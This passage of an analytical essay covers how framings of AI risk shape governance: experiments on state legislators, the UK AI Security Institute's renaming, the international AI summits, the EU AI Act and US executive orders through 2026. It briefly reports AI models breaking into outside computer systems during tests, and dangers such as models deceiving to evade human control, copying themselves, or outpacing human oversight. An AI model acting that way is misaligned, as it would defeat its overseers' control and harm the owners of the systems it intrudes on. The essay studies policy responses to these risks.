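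Raso's reading is persuasive about what the drafters left out, but it gives a lot of weight to wording. The drafters also wanted the code of decision-making algorithms used by public authorities to be open to everyone, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. That principle applies to tools already in use. Because Raso examined one declaration in detail, the article can't show how often a focus on the future goes with voluntary rules.

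### Data that could settle the question

A statistical link would be fairly easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which is enough to calculate correlations. But everyone in that sample was commenting on a regional law, so their preferred level of governance may not have varied much. A better sample would include submissions to city hearings, national consultations and the UN from the same types of organisation. Comparing companies with companies and campaign groups with campaign groups would then reduce the effect of speakers' jobs.

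Each contrast should have its own coders, ideally working from separate passages. A coder who has just read a warning about extinction may assume that its author wants a world authority, even if the author never mentions one. The coders would also need a "not stated" category, since some texts, such as DAIR's philosophy, take no clear position on level. They should record capabilities, timing, certainty and severity separately, so that they don't classify MIRI as expecting a distant danger just because it expects an extreme one.

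An experiment could test the causal link among individuals. Participants would read about an AI failure expected in either two or 30 years that would affect either one city or every country. They would then say which level of government should respond and who should make the decisions. Varying the date and the spread separately would show which changes people's answers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in support for global rules, researchers would need about 400 participants for each date.

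A second experiment would reverse the order. Participants would read about either a new world agency for AI or a new city office with the same duties, then rank present and long-term risks. If the positions reinforce each other, both experiments should find an effect. If only the first finds one, that would mean that concern about certain risks makes people favour global rules, but not the reverse.

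For organisations, researchers could record each group's positions, grants and appearances at international meetings every year, and check which changed first. If groups paid more attention to extinction after they started attending UN meetings, and similar groups that stayed away did not, that would be evidence that attendance influences positions, the direction of mutual reinforcement that currently has less support.

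## How lawmakers respond to competing frames

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested how the public responds to warnings about AI. Legislators may respond differently, because they hear from lobbyists and party leaders and have to choose which bills get a hearing. They are also harder to study, because researchers can pay thousands of citizens to complete a survey, while state legislators may ignore the request.

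*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) provides the strongest evidence because it reports an experiment that randomly assigned messages to lawmakers. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

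The email had six versions, which combined three strategies with two frames. An email could tell a story, offer expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, describe the think tank and link to its website. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics and social effects. Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

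Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. The economic and ethical frames did equally well, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Both results surprised Schiff and Schiff, since AI is a technical subject and policymakers often discuss it as a source of innovation.

### What the clicks can show

The 34 and 28 percent are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many engaged in the control group. If each group contained a third of the offices, or about 2,430, and 5 percent of the control group engaged, then 122 control offices would have engaged, compared with 156 that received expert information and 163 that received a story. If the base rate was only 1 percent, the figures would be 24, 31 and 33. In both cases, stories would have engaged fewer than ten more offices than expert information.

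Low engagement would not be unusual. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46 percent of state legislators opened none of five science emails from summer 2020.

Schiff and Schiff detected no difference between the two frames, but they could have missed a modest one. If one frame raised engagement from 5 percent to 6 percent, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference about half the time. Every email used one of the two frames, so the results can't show whether either attracts more attention than a neutral message about AI.

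Clicking a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A click takes little effort, nobody outside the experiment sees it, and a member of staff may have made it. The control email linked to a think tank's website, which many people would find less tempting than a story about a mistaken arrest. A legislator may also read a fact sheet to argue against it.

Experiments on other topics give further reason to distinguish lawmakers' attention from their support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (2025) describes a series of five trials on substance use. In the first two, stories about the sender's own experience or motivations increased legislators' clicks. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who judged a story only by its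 clicks might therefore choose one that loses votes.

The effects on engagement may also have changed since 2021. Offices responded more in states with little experience of AI policy, and many states have since passed AI laws.

### Whether Congress follows public talk

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether members of Congress talk about AI more when the public does, and whether this depends on the frame. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and include 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: economic innovation, ethics and geopolitical competition. A post could count towards more than one frame.

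The first method compares weekly counts. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, so two series can rise together even if neither affects the other. Schiff used a statistical model that allows for such patterns, then estimated how many extra posts Congress made in a week when public posts were one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the weekly count usually varies.)

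| Frame | Congress's average posts a week | Extra posts | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Economic | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethical | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Geopolitical | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or in economic terms. The results don't quite establish this, because the estimates for the economic and ethical frames are too imprecise to show that the public has less influence on ethics. Each estimate has a margin of error, calculated from the p-values, of about 0.36 posts, which is larger than the gap between them. The evidence of influence is clearest for the economic frame, but Schiff accepts that the public may have some influence on ethics too.

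The percentages may also be a little high, because 1,477 posts over three years average about 9.5 a week, not 6.66. An extra 1.49 posts would be a 16 percent increase over that average.

A shared cause could produce the same pattern. If the White House announced an AI plan on a Monday, members of Congress and the public might both post about it that week. Schiff used a second method that analyses the public, Congress and the newspaper together to test whether an unusual burst of talk by one predicts what the others do in the following weeks. The pattern was similar, and public talk accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's posts about AI. This makes a shared cause less likely but doesn't rule it out, since ordinary users may react to events faster than politicians.

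"The public" here means people who used the #AI hashtag, and Schiff thinks they were probably more interested in innovation than other groups concerned with AI. Some may have worked in the industry, so any influence they had on Congress is not the same as that of voters.

The ethical frame appeared in almost none of Congress's AI posts at the start of 2017 and in about half by the end of 2019, when it had overtaken the economic frame. Among public posts, its share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Newspaper coverage may have contributed to the change in Congress, but its estimated effect on posts using the ethical frame fell just short of statistical significance. The data would not show any influence from campaigners and academics who spoke directly to congressional staff.

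### When ethics divides the parties

A broad frame can attract both parties because it leaves out the disputed details. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with the histories of four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. The survey followed up on the email experiment and ran from December 2021 to early 2022.

In one survey question, legislators had to choose between two opposing frames. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks are fairly easy to address. The second was that these risks are a major concern. Seventy-three percent chose the second (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans).

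The agreement disappeared when the questions became more specific. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, and about 43 of them were Democrats, so the Democratic percentages could be off by 15 points in either direction. The gap on policing is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but the legislators who responded may not resemble the 98 percent who did not.

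The histories of the four laws show how frames affected the text of legislation. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. One representative denied that such bias existed, and a spokesman for defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was the real injustice. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, kept the public's right to inspect them, and passed the bill unanimously.

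Jacobson and colleagues see this as evidence that racial justice triggers partisan loyalties while transparency doesn't. But the supporters changed what the bill required as well as how they described it. Proving that software is free from bias is difficult, and legislators also disagreed about whether it was feasible. Some may have voted for the final version because it demanded less. The American Bail Coalition, an industry group, also helped draft the bill. It represents companies that insure bail bonds and would lose business if courts used software to release more defendants without bail.

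In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The debate had moved from privacy to bias, but the amendment also gave employers more work, so the change in framing may not fully explain the opposition.

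In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a law on discrimination in insurance pricing in a party-line vote. A year later it restricted facial recognition in schools and policing with more Republican support, even though this was a stricter form of regulation. Jacobson and colleagues argue that combining education with policing helped the sponsors avoid a familiar fight over criminal justice. They call this tactic subsystem shopping: placing an issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of success.

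Lobbying explains the difference at least as well. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the first bill or sought major changes to it, and no academics testified. Only two witnesses opposed the second, and six academics supported it. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not tell whether other bills failed because their sponsors chose a divisive frame.

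Their account implies that the ethical frame's success in the email experiment may not carry over to legislation. Republican offices might click on the story of a mistaken arrest as readily as Democratic offices, but still oppose a bill that requires police to report the race of people their software identifies.

### Support for regulation after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected city, township and county officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 in May and June 2023, after it.

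The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no clear change in the effects officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for particular policies. Each official answered only some of these questions, so the researchers may have missed small changes.

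This pattern fits agenda-setting better than a new definition of the problem. Officials who already expected more surveillance and misinformation may have come to see AI as something government had to deal with. The surveys can't confirm this, because each had different respondents and many other things happened that year. The officials also had little reason to think through the details, since 57 percent thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

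The two parties disagreed more about policies than about AI's effects. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring software and of rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair. The last policy combines typical demands of AI safety and AI ethics, so the answers can't show whether officials would have favoured one over the other.

Voters may be less divided over AI than politicians are. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and say in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Legislators may therefore still be able to choose a position before their voters expect a particular one.

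### What lawmakers hear and what they write

Bakiner's 2023 study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act concerns the frames that reach lawmakers. Its title calls the sociotechnical imaginaries in this debate "pluralistic", which suggests that no single vision of AI's future dominated. The responses show what organisations wanted officials to think, but finding out what officials did with the advice would require tracing individual proposals through the amendments to the final Act.

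Competing frames can also share an assumption that nobody disputes. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) studied the EU's approach from 2019 to 2025 in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*. As their title indicates, they think the EU has adopted Silicon Valley's faith in technology as a solution to social problems. If they are right, companies and campaigners could argue for years about the risks of welfare software while officials never seriously considered hiring more caseworkers instead. A study that only compares the two sides' frames would miss the assumption they share.

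*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed what US state policymakers write about AI. It found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports called for balance but emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely.

The committees' focus on economic growth does not necessarily conflict with the finding that 73 percent of state legislators called social and ethical risks a major concern. The committees are not a sample of legislators, and governors created some of them by executive order. A legislator can also worry about AI and still sign a report that is mostly about growth.

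### The untested contrast

None of these results shows how lawmakers respond to the contrast between short- and long-term concerns. The email experiment compared competition with ethics, and its example of an ethics story was an arrest that had already happened. Schiff's ethical frame includes safety as well as bias and transparency, so posts about either kind of concern could count towards it. Hatz and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, in which officials predicted whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States up to 2100. This overall forecast covers a long period, but it doesn't show which risks an official would tackle first.

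Findings about economic and ethical frames may not apply to the contrast between short- and long-term concerns. A state legislator could find a warning about loss of control over AI more alarming than one about a mistaken arrest, find it less believable, or consider it a matter for the federal government. In the last case, the long-term frame would look weak even though the obstacle was the level of government.

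In a new email experiment, researchers could make the same request of lawmakers in every message, such as support for a bill on reporting AI incidents, and change only the example. One version would describe a mistaken arrest, and the other would describe people losing control of a more advanced system.

Testing whether the two concerns compete would require making offices choose between them. The organisers could invite one group of offices to a webinar on present harms, and a second group of the same size to both that webinar and one on loss of control held at the same hour. If 60 offices from the first group register for the session on present harms but only 45 from the second do, the session on loss of control has probably drawn some offices away. If the numbers are about the same, the session on loss of control has attracted offices that would otherwise have stayed away.

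Experiments can also measure whether information changes legislators' positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes testing this while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four of the bills chosen at random. A similar study could give legislators either a short-term or a long-term argument for the same AI bill. With about 75 legislators, it would detect only a large effect, and it would need a caucus willing to let a researcher randomly assign the argument each member hears.

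## What happened when institutions changed their framing

Governments date their mandates, budgets and orders, so researchers can check whether a new frame appeared before, with or after a decision. A frame that came first may have influenced the decision. One that appeared the same day may just be how the government announced it, and one that came later can only have helped to justify it. Even when the frame came first, the timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because an election, a lobbying campaign, a new AI capability or an incident can lead to both the frame and the decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who think that stories about AI narrow its governance, acknowledge that it is unclear how these stories affect policy.

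### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, but it would not regulate companies or decide which models they could release.

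The AI Safety Institute's early tests were to cover four areas: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society (including bias and discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Its original mandate therefore included both short- and long-term concerns, and the paper explicitly included both safety and security. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had appointed a research director for its work on societal impacts.

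On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and a new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

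Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained further in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, while the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also wanted attention to future risks, including those that might come "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) discussed that May, lists six risk areas, including AI systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

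| Area | Mandate in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on society | Dropped |
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept and given more prominence |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime listed | Named as priorities, with a new team |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept, under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and wider effects on society | Included | Kept in part |

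Kyle separated harms that police and security agencies handle from harms that equality campaigners raise, so the government was not choosing long-term concerns over short-term ones. Fraud is as immediate a problem as bias, but the institute gained a team to work on fraud and dropped its focus on bias. AI Now (2025) criticised the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" as well as on bias, but Kyle's letter and the research agenda contradict the claim about risks.

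How much was lost in the change depends on how much work on bias the institute had been doing. In *Fortune*, Meyer (2025) described bias and misinformation as only a "partial focus" of the institute's. Kyle's assurance that others would do this work also has little support. His main example, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a competition that the government had launched in October 2023, before the institute existed, with up to £400,000 to award. The institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million.

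That budget did not increase when the institute was renamed. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million, half of what the department had planned for those four years, but did not say what period the money would cover. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, but it was already expanding quickly before the name changed.

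Several other things could explain the renaming. Labour, which had won the general election in July 2024, published a plan in January 2025 to raise economic growth through AI. Donald Trump, who disliked the word "safety", returned to the White House the same month. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming, so it had a reason to sound welcoming to AI companies. Kyle's stated reason, the growth in dangerous capabilities, is consistent with the work the institute kept but does not explain why it dropped its work on bias.

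The institute's remit did change when it adopted the security frame, but only narrowly, and most of its work consisted of existing tests described in a new way. The frame also explains little about where the institute sits within government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a new prime minister's government abolished the technology department and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

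### The AI summits and "innovation versus regulation"

The international AI summits changed their stated purpose more than the British institute did. The UK government limited the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

| Summit | Emphasis of the leaders' text | Signatories | United States |
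|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits of AI and voluntary measures | More than 80 | Signed |

The shift began before Trump's election, though it is often blamed on him. In Seoul, governments that had signed the Bletchley text, including the Biden administration, put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in the title of their declaration. France then named its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, an agenda it had settled on while Biden was still president.

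In Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, though apparently for different reasons. American officials objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and contained too little on national security. Britain's complaint about clarity was not obviously a request for less governance, although Computing took the refusal as a hint that Britain would pursue innovation without regulation.

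A year later the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration, as MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports. The same administration had refused to sign in Paris, so a change of government cannot explain the different response. The text had changed, and MeriTalk notes that the new declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and for policies that enable innovation matches the administration's position. India may have written the declaration to bring the United States back, or it may have wanted these provisions anyway, since many developing countries care most about access to AI.

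The administration did not soften its rejection of global governance after signing. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), officials presented that rejection as the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty." The number of signatories grew as the texts became less demanding, a trade-off that Cihon and colleagues found in other treaties.

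By then many politicians were presenting AI policy as a choice between innovation and regulation. This dichotomy differs from those over time, level and direction because it pairs a result that governments want, innovation, with one of the tools they use, regulation. A rule can slow innovation, help it or have no effect on it. The British government, for example, argued that the renamed institute would increase public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption.

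The dichotomy reflects a real cost. A £200,000 audit takes a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends £1 million a year, but only 0.002 percent of the budget of a company that spends £10 billion. A legislature can reduce this burden by exempting small firms or paying for their audits. The useful debate is then about which firms should have which duties, and a general preference for innovation does not settle it.

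The framing of innovation versus regulation also divides the debate along a different line from the older dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Bias audits and tests for loss of control are both forms of regulation, so an official who thinks rules hold back industry has a reason to drop both. In principle, this gives the two communities a common interest, although each could try to save its own rules by agreeing to give up the other's.

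It is hard to say what the new frame changed in practice, because the summits never made binding rules. The scientific report on advanced AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley, led by Yoshua Bengio, outlasted the shift, and new editions appeared just before both the Paris and New Delhi meetings. The change of host and agenda came first, and the American election strengthened it. The contrast between innovation and regulation mostly described a change that was already happening.

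### Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses both present harms and the risks of very capable AI, so institutions do not have to choose between them. The Act has rules for particular uses of AI and separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, and the two parts entered the text at different times.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for regulating AI focused on its uses. It proposed banning a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. Developers of high-risk systems would have to check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties depended on a system's intended purpose. A language model that a bank, a hospital and a school can each adapt has no single intended purpose, so the proposal placed few duties on the company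 that built it.

National governments noticed the gap early. Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations in the Council of the EU, added an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, though mainly to say that its developers would not automatically have the duties that apply to high-risk systems. France, the next chair, proposed real obligations in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. Officials had written the text before that release, so neither ChatGPT nor the extinction warnings of 2023 can explain how general-purpose AI entered the law.

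Warnings about powerful AI probably help to explain why the EU's AI Act became stricter. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules designed for very powerful AI. In June the Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. Process tracing relies on this kind of evidence, in which a frame was in use before the decision and identifiable people took it up. But the same politicians could also see ChatGPT's success, and many were at least as worried about copyright and disinformation as about losing control of AI.

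A dispute framed as innovation versus regulation nearly removed the binding rules on foundation models from the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. In December, negotiators reached a compromise with two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

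The EU AI Act presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The legislators' examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and failures of alignment, as well as harmful bias and discrimination. A single provision therefore covers concerns that researchers usually assign to opposing camps.

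The history of the EU AI Act also counts against the idea that long-term concerns crowd out short-term ones, at least during drafting. While negotiators were adding rules for general-purpose models, they also lengthened the list of banned uses. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, neither of which the 2021 proposal had banned. The negotiators did weaken the rules on high-risk uses in one respect, by exempting some systems that perform only a narrow task. But companies had asked for that exemption because of cost, and it had nothing to do with existential risk.

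The EU's implementation of the law shows more signs of competition. The first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. The final code requires those developers to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that discrimination is not one of them.

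The rules on uses have also moved more slowly than those on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, saying this would simplify the rules and help European companies compete. It did not propose the same delay for general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

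The difference is partly practical. The Commission itself supervises a small number of model developers, while thousands of firms need technical standards for high-risk systems, and the standards bodies were late in producing them. The EU could include both short- and long-term concerns in the law, but people affected by biased hiring software may wait longer for its protection than people worried about bioweapons.

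### The US order of 2023 and its reversal

In October 2023 President Biden used the same kind of technical threshold in an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress and the next president can cancel. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>.

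A common approximation for the number of operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the order's threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup>), and the EU's after a tenth as many.

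When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had used that much computation, so the threshold was aimed at future systems. The dangers cited in the order included a model's ability to evade human control through deception. But the threshold counts the operations used in training, which are only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a fixed threshold misses more of the systems it was meant to catch.

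The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 election platform, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed another order, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required officials to review everything they had done under Biden's order.

This is the clearest case in these histories of a frame that came before the decision. The people who used the frame in the summer repealed the order in the winter. But the election made the repeal possible, and partisanship could explain much of it, since Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, on subjects from immigration to climate. The frame is more useful for explaining what replaced the order, because a president who only wanted to undo his predecessor's work had no need to make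 innovation the test for every remaining policy.

The new policy still addressed some of the dangers of AI. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center continued to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's main guidance on AI risk. Britain had made a similar choice in February 2025. Both governments kept security in their AI policy and dropped bias. They were led by parties on opposite sides of politics, so neither party's ideology is enough to explain the choice.

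### The White House Accord

Federal officials resumed reviewing frontier models before the administration adopted new terms for them. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, and the government drew up but did not publish a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the government to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objecting to what they called a confidential process.

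On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so agencies had to start using the term before it was legally defined.

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Federal agencies now have to use nearly the same word for software that sorts benefit claims. Counting the word in official documents to measure concern about long-term risk would therefore show a surge in late 2026 that reflects a style instruction.

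On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

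That summary may understate the Accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into binding rules, and officials have since set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), officials said on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls would be due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed. Auditors can also be lenient with the companies that hire them, so the first useful evidence will be whether any auditor reports a failure and how the company responds.

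The word "super intelligence" cannot have caused the government's interest in frontier models, because the June order came almost four months earlier. The word accompanied the Accord and gave that safety agreement an optimistic tone that an administration hostile to regulation could accept. The agreement more likely came about because AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests that summer, the companies had reason to prefer promises they could help write over laws from Congress or the states, and many of their employees had begun to ask for much more.

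### Long-term arguments return

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Unlike the pause letter of 2023, it asked for governments to have the means to slow development if they decided to.

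Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, as did Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei set out what a law might contain:

- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders
- independent evaluators working inside the laboratories
- government power to block risky training
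- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period would apply at one point in the process, so how much it slows development depends on how quickly laboratories produce new generations of models. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by about half but would make little difference to a two-year one.

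David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible for some of the proposals, because large companies can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than small ones, and a company that helps write a law can make sure its own practices satisfy it. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mainly delay whoever has the strongest model and give rivals time to catch up. Testing Sacks's claim would require checking which companies a bill exempts and who controls the evaluators. If a company's support were enough to make a rule "capture", the label would also apply to the rules in the Accord, which Sacks's own administration negotiated with the same companies.

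Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. An article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), objects that the bill could cover systems people already use. Here again the boundary between present and future AI shifts, but this bill would attach criminal penalties to it. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

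Sanders is warning Congress about both extinction and job losses, contrary to the stereotype that people who worry about extinction neglect present harms. In October 2025 his committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. So far, neither the employees' letter nor the bill has produced a binding federal rule. The Accord, which came two months after the letter, contains audits and internal controls but does not oblige anyone to slow down. Long-term arguments have won attention and powerful supporters, but they have not yet changed institutions.

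Britain's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name but has still warned that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 about the letter in which the institute gave this warning. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that it was "highly uncertain" about this possibility, but that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The government published the letter at Burnham's request.

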